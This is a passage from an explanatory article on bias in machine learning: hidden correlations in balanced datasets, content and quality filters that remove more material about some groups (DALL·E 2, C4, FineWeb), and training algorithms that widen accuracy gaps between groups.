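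The last row shows that three numbers are enough to do better than chance. Meister and colleagues think this is because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up and have lighter skin. More of the men are also running or jumping, while more of the women are standing still. The researchers found similar patterns after balancing the numbers of men and women, and in OpenImages, another large photo collection.

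They conclude that removing all such cues is largely infeasible, because some, such as skateboards, are also objects the model has to recognise. When they applied a pixel-erasing version of Wang and colleagues' critic, 76.8% of the erased pixels were in the background rather than on the person.

That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because people occupy on average only 13% to 18% of the picture in COCO, and erasing pixels at random would have taken even more from the background. The more successful version of the critic worked on the classifier's internal representation and erased no pixels. It lost little accuracy, but an attacker could still identify gender 64.9% of the time in COCO, so some cues remained. Meister and colleagues also stress that a cue is not necessarily harmful, and that a model trained for some other task may not use it. They recommend measuring performance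 separately for each group and designing models that take group membership into account.

### Why there are never enough pictures

A developer who learns about the children could label and balance them too. This works for one extra attribute, but each further yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of combinations. With k attributes there are 2ᵏ combinations, and each needs equal numbers of men and women, which makes 2ᵏ⁺¹ cells to fill. The table shows how many images each cell would get if the 22,826 COCO training images were spread evenly.

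| Attributes to balance | Cells | Images per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5,707 |
| 5 | 64 | 357 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 11 |
| 15 | 65,536 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 2,097,152 | 0.01 |

Real pictures are spread unevenly across combinations, so the data run out sooner than they would with an even spread. If a combination occurs in 30 pictures of men and 2 of women, balancing it by dropping pictures leaves 4 of the 32, and a combination that occurs only with men loses all its pictures.

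The developer could instead balance each attribute separately, as Wang and colleagues did. That requires far fewer pictures but doesn't balance combinations of attributes. Suppose 50 of 100 men appear with both a dog and a pizza and the other 50 with neither, while 50 of 100 women appear with only a dog and 50 with only a pizza. Dogs appear with half of each sex, and so do pizzas, but everyone pictured with exactly one of the two is a woman and everyone else is a man. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) point out in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* that models can exploit such combinations even when each attribute is balanced.

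Even balancing each object separately can be too demanding. When Tokas and colleagues required exactly equal numbers of men and women for every object in COCO, they could use only 12 kinds of object. One classifier they trained to predict gender from the balanced pictures still relied on skis and ski poles, which were not among the 12.

### Why random groups gave a different result

One experiment appears to contradict Wang and colleagues. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) found no amplification when group and label were uncorrelated in the training data. They used small pictures of clothes and everyday objects, and divided the categories at random into a positive and a negative class. They created two artificial groups by inverting some pictures, so that light areas became dark. They inverted each positive picture with probability ½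 − ε and each negative one with probability ½ + ε, so inversion was unrelated to class at ε = 0 and determined it at ε = ½.

Amplification was zero at ε = 0 and consistently positive at intermediate values. At ε = ½, it was zero again for the clothes, where the bias was already at its maximum. It was negative for the everyday objects at ε = ½, probably because the model could not always tell which pictures were inverted.

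The two studies created balance in different ways. Hall and colleagues chose which pictures to invert at random. Apart from chance differences, this balanced everything else in the pictures too, labelled or not, just as random assignment in a drug trial balances patient characteristics that the doctors never recorded. Nobody assigned gender at random to the people in COCO. Wang and colleagues could only match the pictures by their labels, and the backgrounds, poses and colours remained different. (Groups can also have different error rates without any hidden correlation, for instance if one group's pictures are harder to classify.)

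Tokas and colleagues did the opposite and planted a hidden correlation in balanced data. They took 288 COCO pictures each of men with a sink, women with a sink, men without one and women without one. In some pictures they changed a single pixel to mark the correct class. They marked more pictures of men than of women among those with a sink, and more of women than of men among those without. A classifier trained on this set was about 55% accurate on unmarked pictures and 71% to 75% accurate on a test set marked in the same way. It had learned a cue that was distributed unequally between men and women, which counting the labels could not have revealed.

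The zero that Hall and colleagues reported at ε = 0 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because of how they measured amplification. They used a measure from Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*. For each combination of group and label, it takes the predicted rate minus the true rate. The difference counts as positive if the combination is overrepresented in the data, and with its sign reversed if it is not. In exactly balanced data no combination is overrepresented, so every sign is reversed. The cooking example then gives

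−(5) − (−5) − (−15) − (15) = 0,

where the first two numbers are the changes for women cooking and not cooking, and the last two are those for men. They always cancel, because the rates of cooking and not cooking add up to 100% in each group. The measure is therefore zero despite the 20-point gap. Hall and colleagues' data were balanced only approximately, but then chance would decide whether a gap counted as positive or negative, and the average over 20 runs would still tend towards zero. The random assignment is a better reason to believe their result than the measurement is.

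The same problem appears in real data. Tokas and colleagues balanced COMPAS, a dataset about people who had been arrested, so that it contained 874 white and 874 Black people who were arrested again within two years, and the same number of each who were not. They trained a decision tree on five features: age, number of prior offences and three counts of juvenile offences. It predicted a new arrest for 603 of the 1,748 white people (34%) and 800 of the 1,748 Black people (46%), but the measure that Hall and colleagues used was exactly zero. When trained on the unbalanced data, the tree had predicted a new arrest for 45% of white people and 51% of Black people, so balancing the labels widened the gap from 7 points to 11. This result is a reason for caution, but one kind of model with five features can't establish a general rule.

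Hall and colleagues also found what makes amplification worse when a correlation does exist. They blended two pictures, one showing the group and the other the class, and varied which was more visible. Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. Gender is often easier to recognise in a photograph than a particular activity, which may help explain why amplification was larger in imSitu than in COCO. Once the training set passed a certain size, adding more data reduced amplification, so balancing a dataset by discarding most of it can offset some of the benefit.

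### Where balancing works better

Hirota and colleagues tried to approximate random assignment with an image generator. They masked the people in COCO pictures and used the generator to paint a man into some versions of each scene and a woman into others, so that both genders appeared with the same objects, colours and background. Because generators also produce stereotypes, the researchers made 30 versions for each gender and used automatic filters to pick the one that best preserved the original objects and colours. Human raters judged the objects near the person to be similar to the original in 57% of the selected pictures, compared with 9% without the filters.

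They compared this with two ordinary ways of balancing, using a leakage score where zero means no amplification. Accuracy is the mean average precision, out of 100, of a ResNet-50 classifier.

| Training data | Amplification | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.4 | 66.4 |
| Balanced by dropping pictures | 12.2 | 58.3 |
| Balanced by repeating pictures | 9.7 | 62.6 |
| A man and a woman painted into every scene | 7.5 | 66.0 |

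Dropping pictures did little, much as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but repeating pictures from the rarer group helped noticeably. The painted pictures nearly halved amplification with almost no loss of accuracy. The critic method cut amplification further, to 3.3, but reduced accuracy to 63.3.

Adding painted pictures to the real ones created a new hidden correlation. The generator painted in whichever gender the original lacked, and most of the originals showed men, so traces of the generator became a sign that the person was a woman. The researchers tested this by repainting a random body part in real test pictures, without changing anyone's gender. A classifier trained on the mixture predicted 3.7 men for every woman on the untouched pictures, but only 1.5 on the repainted ones. For a classifier trained only on painted pictures, the ratio barely changed, from 1.9 to 1.8.

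Balancing also requires less sacrifice when data are plentiful. For *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 models of the CLIP type, which learn to match pictures with captions, on datasets of up to a billion pairs. Removing the correlations between gender and occupation meant discarding only about 10% of the examples. Balancing reduced both the models' general preference for "man" over "woman" in pictures that gave no evidence of either, and their association of occupations with one gender. The general preference fell quickly, even when only the last tenth of training used balanced data. The occupational stereotypes weakened gradually, in proportion to the time spent on balanced data.

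The researchers anticipated hidden correlations. A model might associate pilots with men even if the dataset has as many female pilots as male ones, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. They used a language model to list likely proxies, such as computers and briefcases, and balanced those too. This reduced the general preference further but left occupational stereotypes stronger than balancing without the proxies did, probably because the data could not satisfy all the conditions at once. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but is "insufficient" for fair behaviour when the model is later used.

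Developers have since used similar methods in released models. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a family of image-text models whose developers applied "de-biasing filters" to the training data. They report more balanced quality across culturally diverse data, but they also added multilingual data, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the filters alone.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on how much direct balancing might achieve at this scale, in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They used classifiers to label the perceived gender of about 200 million people in LAION-400M, a collection of pictures and captions from the web. For each of some 2,600 words for occupations, social roles and personal traits, they calculated how often the word appeared with pictures of women, and compared this with the gender bias of models trained on the same or similar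 data. In most comparisons, these counts explained 60% to 70% of the variation in bias between words, both in CLIP models and in the image generator Stable Diffusion.

So the correlations a developer can count seem to matter most. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the remaining variation in bias to indirect links between words, more complex patterns in the data and amplification by the models. However, they did not retrain a model on rebalanced data, and balancing would not necessarily remove 60% of the bias just because a count predicts 60% of its variation.

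## Filters that remove harmful content and shift group balance

Developers of large models also discard data for reasons other than balance, most often to keep a model from learning pornography, violence or abuse. These filters can remove more material about one group than about another, even though they use no information about anyone's sex or race.

### How a filter changes the proportions

Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, and that 100 of the women's pictures and 40 of the men's are sexual. A perfect filter removes those 140 and leaves 900 pictures of women and 960 of men. Now suppose that only 40 pictures of each sex are sexual, but the filter also misclassifies 60 harmless pictures of women, perhaps in swimwear, as sexual. Removing all of these also leaves 900 pictures of women and 960 of men.

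In general, the share of a group's material that a filter removes is

h × d + (1 − h) × f,

where h is the share that is harmful, d the share of the harmful material that the filter catches, and f the share of the harmless material that it removes by mistake. Counting what is left does not reveal which of these differs between the groups, but the remedy depends on it. A more accurate filter would rescue the swimwear pictures. It would do nothing about a collection in which the sexual pictures really do show more women.

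A filter can easily remove more harmless material than harmful material, because most material is harmless. If 1% of a collection is harmful, and a filter removes all of it but also 4% of the rest, about four-fifths of what it removes is harmless.

### The missing women in DALL·E 2's training data

The best-documented case is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2. In 2022, *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* described how the company prepared hundreds of millions of captioned pictures to train it. OpenAI trained classifiers to find violent and sexual images and set them to miss as few as possible, accepting many false alarms. It reasoned that teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those pictures did not break OpenAI's content rules.

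To check the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit material, as intended. But when the prompt was "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men.

OpenAI suspected both causes described above: the dataset might show women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifiers might be biased. The filters worked on images alone, so the company could use the captions as a separate check. After filtering, "woman" was 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" was 6% less frequent.

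Losses of this size barely change an even split. From 50 women and 50 men, the filter would leave 43 women and 47 men, or 48% and 52%. That shift is too small to notice in a handful of generated pictures, so the average loss cannot explain what happened to the CEOs.

The results for a single prompt can shift much further because a filter may remove images unevenly. It might spare most pictures of women but remove many from one setting, such as glossy stock photographs. OpenAI published no counts for the CEO prompt, but suppose the share of women fell from 25% to 5%. To cause that fall by itself, a filter that removed 6% of the male CEOs would have had to remove about 85% of the female ones. It seems more likely that the generator amplified a smaller shift in the data, as PULSE did with cats and dogs.

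### Reweighting the pictures that remain

OpenAI did not put the removed pictures back. It gave the remaining ones different weights, so that some counted for more in the training loss. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and the filtered dataset.
2. Train a classifier to guess which dataset each picture came from.
3. Give each picture in the filtered dataset the weight P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture).

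If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the picture's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. By Bayes' rule, this ratio estimates how many times more common such pictures were before filtering than after, so weighting pictures by it restores the old proportions.

OpenAI illustrates the idea with a dataset of half cats and half dogs. The filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, which leaves two-thirds cats and one-third dogs. A classifier that can only tell cats from dogs would give each dog a weight of (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5 and each cat (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75. Each dog then counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the equal balance.

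The method works only if the classifier is fairly crude. Every picture that survived the filter was also in the unfiltered data, and filtering raised each one's share of the data by the same factor. A perfect classifier would therefore give them all the same weight, which would not correct the imbalance. OpenAI wanted a classifier that recognised broad categories without learning the filter's exact rule, so it trained only one linear layer on top of a small CLIP model.

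With the weights applied, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1% of their original values. OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered model with the weights, and its output on the prompts that had shown a bias came much closer to the unfiltered model's. The company gives no figures for this change in output. Word counts are an indirect measure, since many captions of pictures of women never use the word "woman".

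Reweighting also cannot restore a type of image that the filter removed completely. It was meant to match the unfiltered model, which already produced more male CEOs than female ones, so that older bias needed a separate remedy. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a later measure, which the company developed partly from biased images that early users reported.

### What DALL·E 3 changed

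For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This enlarged the training set, and the company says it reduced the bias against generating images of women.

The system card does not compare models trained with the old and new filters, so the size of the improvement is unknown. In early trials, the people in DALL·E 3's images tended to be white, young and female. OpenAI addressed this outside the training data by having ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to specify more varied people. Early versions of this rewriting sometimes added people to scenes that the user had wanted empty.

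### Word lists and dialect

Text filters can be much simpler than image classifiers. C4, a collection of web pages used to train many language models, excludes every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt C4 without this step and compared the two versions. The list had removed 30 million of 395 million pages (8%) but 21% of the text, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. The researchers then used a classifier to sort pages by the variety of English they most resembled.

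| Variety of English | Pages removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Only 31% of the removed pages were in largely sexual clusters. Others concerned medicine, science or law. Words for sexual orientation were the identity terms most strongly associated with removal. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. The filter therefore made many mistakes, but most of the sampled pages were the kind it was meant to remove.

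The dialect figures are less certain than they look. The classifier was trained on tweets. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to check its results on C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in only 23% of the pages to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Some of the 42% may therefore be pages whose removal mattered little.

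Deas and colleagues also found that the word list had removed many texts that the three speakers considered stereotyping or unsuitable for a model to produce, although the speakers rarely agreed on which ones.

### Quality filters

Most developers also filter for quality. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages, and kept the pages that resembled the first group. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers.

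Articles from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was small when the researchers held the others constant. For example, the average score rose by one percentage point when local home values doubled, or when the share of adults with a degree rose by 17 percentage points. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Topic and style affected the filter's scores more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points. Topic and style can therefore act as proxies for where a writer comes from. The scores had little to do with accuracy, since Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between reliable and unreliable news sites.

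### Audits of newer filters

Quality filters have since become much stricter. FineWeb-Edu, for example, keeps only web pages that a classifier rates as educational. Deas and colleagues labelled 0.0009% of its documents as African American English, compared with 0.03% of FineWeb, the larger collection it was made from. They also tested 16 automated filters on web pages, and 13 gave lower average scores to African American English than to the English associated with white Americans. But they chose these pages with the same unreliable classifier they had used to label dialect, so some of the low-scoring pages may have been lists of keywords mislabelled as African American English.

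The direction of the shift depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, used a database to look up people named on web pages and counted how many mentions each filter would remove. Their "post-colonial" group includes people from former colonies and from minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
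|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to popular web articles | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list removed women at nearly twice the rate of men, but it removed so little that women's share of all mentions fell only from 21.5% to 21.2%. The filter for similarity to popular web articles raised that share to 24.7%. Some groups can lose more than these averages show. The most common occupation among the Western women whom the harm filters removed was pornographic actor, which suggests that part of the gap comes from the pages' content rather than the filters' mistakes.

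*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's list flagged 77% of the sentences about transgender people and 49% of those about cisgender people, while a list of slurs flagged a slightly larger share of the sentences about cisgender people. The sample left out every sentence that passed all four filters, so these shares are not removal rates.

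Two students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so that figure probably overstates the filters' usual error rate.

Most of these audits count text and do not train a model on what is left, so there is less evidence that the losses affect language models. A 2023 survey, *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, cites two studies from 2021 in which removing toxic training text marginalised dialects and mentions of minorities. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, suggests that quality filters are the likelier cause. A model trained on Dolma, an open text collection, predicted a slang term less well if Dolma's quality filter gave low scores to sentences containing it. Toxicity scores had no significant relationship with how well the model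 predicted the terms.

Outsiders can rarely repeat such checks on commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and concluded that most developers no longer disclose their filtering code or its results.

### The case for filtering, and its cost

Filters reduce the harm they target. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that an automatic scorer rated 0.6% of the documents in C4, which was filtered with a word list, as toxic, compared with 4.3% of the documents used to train GPT-2, which were not filtered this way. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 language models on differently filtered data, and the models trained without toxic text produced less of it (*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023).

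Quality filters instead made the models produce more toxic text, although they improved performance on most tasks. The audit by Stranisci and Hardmeier suggests why. Their filter for similarity to popular web articles kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of the toxic ones, so toxic sentences made up a larger share of what remained.

The performance gains may also depend on how much computation is used in training. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a small sample of the web and on five filtered versions of it. The filtered versions gave better results when computation was limited, but the unfiltered sample beat all five with enough computation and a large enough model. The researchers estimate that for a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered data could overtake filtered data at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They measured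 how well the models predicted ordinary text, and did not test for abuse or group gaps. In German, where less text is available, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that several passes over a small, strictly filtered set worked better than one pass over a larger one.

Removing toxic text from training data also makes a model worse at recognising abuse, because it has fewer examples to learn from. When Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned their models to detect hate speech and other offensive language, those pre-trained on toxicity-filtered data did worse. This matters for the groups that abuse targets, because platforms use such models to moderate posts.

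Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the reverse by adding toxic text. They trained language models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training data. As that share rose, the models became better at detecting toxic statements, and the text they generated became more toxic.

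The researchers then adjusted the models' internal numbers while they generated text, to steer them away from toxicity. Afterward, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than the one trained only on clean text, though the benefit reversed when the share of 4chan text was too high. Li and colleagues think that exposure to abuse gives a model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which a developer can suppress with less damage to the model's other abilities. A developer who keeps toxic text for this reason needs the later adjustment, because without it the model is more abusive than one trained on filtered data.

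## Learning algorithms that serve some groups worse on balanced data

Suppose a developer has avoided the problems described so far, so the groups are equal in size, their labels match, and no filter or hidden correlation favours either one. The trained model can still be less accurate for one group, because it depends on the learning algorithm as well as the data.

### Why many models fit the same data

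The points (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie on the line y = x. They also lie on every curve of the form

y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2),

whatever the value of c. At x = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 3 + 2c, so the two points don't settle what to predict there. A large neural network has far more freedom than this, since it often has more parameters than training examples, and many different settings of those parameters fit every example.

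The parameter settings that training produces depend on the algorithm's inductive bias. Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which adjusts parameters in small steps to lower the loss. Networks trained this way tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. Bell and Sagun cite several studies of this tendency, known as simplicity bias. It is often useful because simple rules tend to work better on new examples, but it also favours any group whose pattern is simpler.

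Suppose groups A and B are equal in size, but the cue that gives the right answer is strong for A and faint for B. Each pass over the training data removes 20% of the remaining error for A but only 5% for B.

| Passes over the data | Error left, group A | Error left, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 45 points |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 49 points |
| 20 | 1% | 36% | 35 points |
| 50 | 0% | 8% | 8 points |
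| 100 | 0% | 1% | 1 point |

In a linear model, which adds up weighted features, the speed of learning depends on how much a cue varies and on the share of examples that contain it. Balancing the groups equalises the share but not the variation.

Longer training closes the gap in this example, but real networks can fit every training example from both groups and still make more mistakes on new people from one group.

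### When two groups share one model

A gap can also arise because the groups need different values of the same parameter. Suppose an employer predicts job performance from a test score, with both measured relative to the group's average. Performance is exactly twice the score in group A and equal to the score in group B. The scores have a variance of 4 in A and 1 in B, and the groups are again equal in size. If the model predicts w times the score, its average squared error is

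½ × 4(w − 2)² + ½ × 1(w − 1)².

The combined error is lowest at w = 1.8. The error is then 4 × 0.2² = 0.16 for group A and 0.8² = 0.64 for group B, four times as large. A separate model for each group would have made no errors. The shared model is closer to A's rule because A's scores vary more, so the same deviation in w produces a larger error for A.

Bell and Sagun base their measure on this comparison between separate and joint training:

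- The estimated gap, d̃, is the difference in test accuracy between two models, each trained and tested on one group alone.
- The observed gap, d, is the difference in test accuracy between the groups when a single model learns from both.
- The amplification factor is k = d / d̃.

For example, if models trained separately on two groups are 95% and 85% accurate, the estimated gap is 10 points. If a joint model is 94% and 82% accurate on the same groups, the observed gap is 12 points and k is 1.2. When k is above 1, joint training has widened the gap beyond what the difficulty of each group alone would predict, which Bell and Sagun call "difficulty amplification".

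### The experiments with CIFAR-100

To measure k under controlled conditions, Bell and Sagun made artificial groups from the small photographs in CIFAR-100. One group was an easy pair of categories, such as flowers and aquatic mammals, and the other was a hard pair, such as medium-sized mammals and carnivores. They merged the two pairs into a task with two classes, each containing one category from each pair. The groups were equal in size and had the same proportions of the two classes.

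ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, learned the easy group faster but eventually classified all the training pictures correctly. On new pictures, it was still less accurate for the hard group, and the gap was larger than between models trained separately on each group. The separate models each had half as many training pictures but were more accurate on average, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result. Bell and Sagun found similar patterns with pictures of clothes and with handwritten letters.

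They then repeated the experiment on 30 such tasks and estimated k for different models and settings.

| Model or change | Amplification factor k |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.19 ± 0.12 |
| LeNet, a much simpler network | 0.84 ± 0.04 |
| Making ResNet-18 wider | Falls quickly to almost 1 |
| Training ResNet-18 for longer | Peaks at about 1.2 early on, then settles slightly above 1 |
| Penalising large parameters (weight decay) | Hardly changes |
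| Adding a gradient penalty | Falls below 1 at every setting tested |

LeNet's low figure is only weak evidence in its favor, because the simpler networks had poor accuracy overall, and a model that learns little about either group has less room to perform better on one of them. The models with high average accuracy consistently amplified the gap. The evidence for ResNet-18 alone is less firm, because if the margin of 0.12 is a standard error, its k is only about 1.6 standard errors above 1.

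Developers often stop training early to save computation or to avoid overfitting, where a model fits quirks of its training data. In these experiments, stopping near the early peak in amplification would have left more of it in the final model.

The gradient penalty limits how sharply the model's output changes when the input changes slightly. It adds this term to the loss:

10 × (‖∇f(x)‖ − C)²

Here ‖∇f(x)‖ is the steepness of the output and C is a target chosen by the developer. Bell and Sagun expected a low C to favour simple solutions and a high C to favour complex ones. But k fell below 1 in both cases, so the penalty may work for some reason other than countering the preference for simplicity.

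### Equal numbers of faces

The same effect appeared with FairFace, a collection of face photographs that paid annotators labelled by perceived age, gender and race. Bell and Sagun selected equal numbers from each racial group and matched the groups' age distributions, so race did not help predict the age labels. They then trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to place each face in one of nine age ranges.

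The model was least accurate on faces labelled Black. In all but one comparison with another group, the accuracy gap was larger than predicted from separate training. For faces labelled white, the differences from other groups were always smaller than predicted. Joint training therefore affected the groups differently, and a single average k would have hidden this.

Bell and Sagun found a similar problem with Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world. With equal numbers from four income levels, the gap between the poorest households and those at each other level was larger than predicted. This test was less well controlled, because they could not match the kinds of object across income levels and used a network pre-trained on other photographs.

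To narrow the gap on FairFace, the researchers unbalanced the training set by putting back the photographs of Black people that they had discarded to equalise the groups. That group then had about 1.6 times as many images as each of the others, and the gap between it and every other group shrank. Keeping the balanced set but showing the model each Black face twice as often also helped, though less. Repeating images gives a group more weight in the loss, while adding new photographs also gives the model new information.

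The job-test example shows how unequal numbers can produce more equal results. With twice as many people from group B as from group A, the best value of w falls from 1.8 to 1.67, and the error is 0.44 for both groups. For group A, this is an increase from 0.16. The average of the two groups' errors also rises slightly, from 0.40 to 0.44.

The factor of 1.6 reflected how many photographs were available, so it isn't a target for other projects. A developer has to train a model, measure its gaps, collect more data for the group it serves worst and train again. Another model may need a different mixture. An audit that requires equal numbers from each group would reject the mixture that worked here.

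### Where balance closes the gap and where it doesn't

In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained models to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions in images. They varied the mix of patients while keeping the two diagnoses equally common. The basic model was more accurate for men when trained on mostly male patients, but performed about equally well for both sexes when trained on equal numbers of men and women.

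For age, by contrast, the models were most accurate for patients aged 50 or under whatever the mix, even when that group made up only 5% of the training set and patients over 80 made up 35%. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that wrinkles and changes in pigment obscure the signs of cancer in older skin. The differences between age groups were smaller in the set with mostly older patients, but that set also had fewer images. The researchers ran each condition only five times and did no statistical tests, so small differences may be due to chance.

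A more balanced dataset can considerably reduce racial disparities in face recognition. *SynthFaces* (2026) compares models by dividing each model's error rate for the worst-served racial group by its error rate for the best-served group. A model trained on a demographically balanced set of synthetic faces had a mean ratio of 1.10 across five tests, compared with 1.53 for a model trained on another synthetic set, Vec2Face. However, the datasets may differ in more than balance, and the fairer model was less accurate overall.

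Equal results can also come from making the best-served group worse off. *Frequency Matters* (2025) compares a face recognition model trained on equal numbers of African, Asian, Indian and white faces with models that were each trained without one of these groups. Only omitting white faces reduced the measured bias, and it did so largely because accuracy on white faces dropped sharply.

### A theory that includes balanced groups

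Experiments can test only a few combinations of model and dataset. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, therefore derived the gaps mathematically for a much simpler kind of model. Their setting resembles the job-test example, with many features instead of one. Each group s has its own spread of features Σₛ, its own correct weights wₛ and its own amount of random error in the labels, σₛ². The model uses ridge regression, which finds the weights w that minimise

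average squared error + λ × (sum of the squared weights).

The second term is called regularisation. A larger λ keeps the weights closer to zero, which makes the model less likely to fit noise. Subramonian and colleagues also passed the features through a random transformation to vary the number of parameters, as one would in a neural network.

They compared test errors as Bell and Sagun did. EDD is the gap between models trained separately, ODD is the gap under joint training, and ADD = ODD / EDD corresponds to k. Both gaps are absolute values, so ADD alone cannot show whether the same group is worse off in both cases.

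The theory predicts amplification in some settings even when the groups are equal in size and contain no misleading correlations. Simulations closely matched the predictions. Amplification was especially strong in models with many parameters when the number of features was close to the number of training examples. In other settings ADD was below 1, which means joint training reduced bias.

Regularisation limits how far the model can adapt to either group. With a very large λ, all the weights are close to zero whether one model is trained on both groups or a separate model on each, and ADD is close to 1. As λ shrinks, models with more parameters than examples generally amplify the gap more, while smaller models generally reduce it. An intermediate λ may therefore work best, but a developer would have to find it by measuring both accuracy and the gap.

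Subramonian and colleagues used the same results to study training time, since stopping early has roughly the same effect as a large λ. For models with many parameters, their theory predicts that amplification rises with training and then levels off. Bell and Sagun instead found that amplification in ResNet-18 peaked early and then declined. The theory concerns linear models, which may explain the difference, but these conflicting results mean that longer training is not a general remedy.

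Training one network on both groups can narrow the gap between them. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random and trained networks to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They deliberately mislabelled 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones. A network trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red, but the gap nearly disappeared when one network learned from both. The joint network could learn the shapes from the better-labelled red digits and apply them to the green ones.

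### Results that depend on unequal groups or misleading cues

*Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) derives exactly how a linear model changes during training. In one case, the two groups are equal in size and follow the same rule, but group membership also correlates with the label. With the paper's values, a model that used group membership as a shortcut would be right 90% of the time. The model learns this shortcut about 160 times faster than the true rule, but later abandons it and learns the rule almost perfectly.

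Jain and colleagues found that when the groups differ in size, the advantage can switch from one to the other during training. The model first improves faster for the group whose features vary more, even if that group is smaller. By the end of training, the groups' relative size matters more. An audit halfway through could therefore identify the wrong group as disadvantaged.

A shortcut has to correlate with the label to win this race. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a simple linear model, which learns a misleading cue before the true one if

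βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c.

Here βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the misleading and the true cue, and α is how often the misleading cue agrees with the label. If the misleading cue is twice as strong as the true cue and agrees with the label 90% of the time, the left side is 1.6 times the right, so the model learns the misleading cue first. If the misleading cue and the label are unrelated, α is ½ and the left side is zero. Bias then cannot arise in this way, though it can still arise as it did in the job-test example.

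In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) assume a large majority and a small minority, and split the total loss into a part for each group. When the minority's part is small enough, the best model for everyone is very close to the best model for the majority alone. Training can therefore bring the loss close to its minimum before the model has learned much about the minority, and the remaining training can take a long time.

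They tested this on photographs in ten categories by cutting one category to a fraction of its normal size. They recorded when ResNet-18 reached 90% accuracy on the whole training set, and how much more training it needed to reach 90% on the rare category.

| Size of the rare category, relative to the others | Extra training needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 292% |
| 10% | 164% |
| 30% | 113% |
| 80% | 0% |

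The delay disappeared well before the categories were equal, so it cannot explain the FairFace result. The delay can still affect a dataset that is balanced only overall, because a combination of attributes may be rare. Bachoc and colleagues found that women with high incomes, who made up 3% of the examples in a census dataset, needed 416% more training. They recommend larger networks and longer training, but warn that large networks can pick up misleading correlations. Their measurements are for training examples, so they do not show how well the models would serve new people.

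### Many weak features

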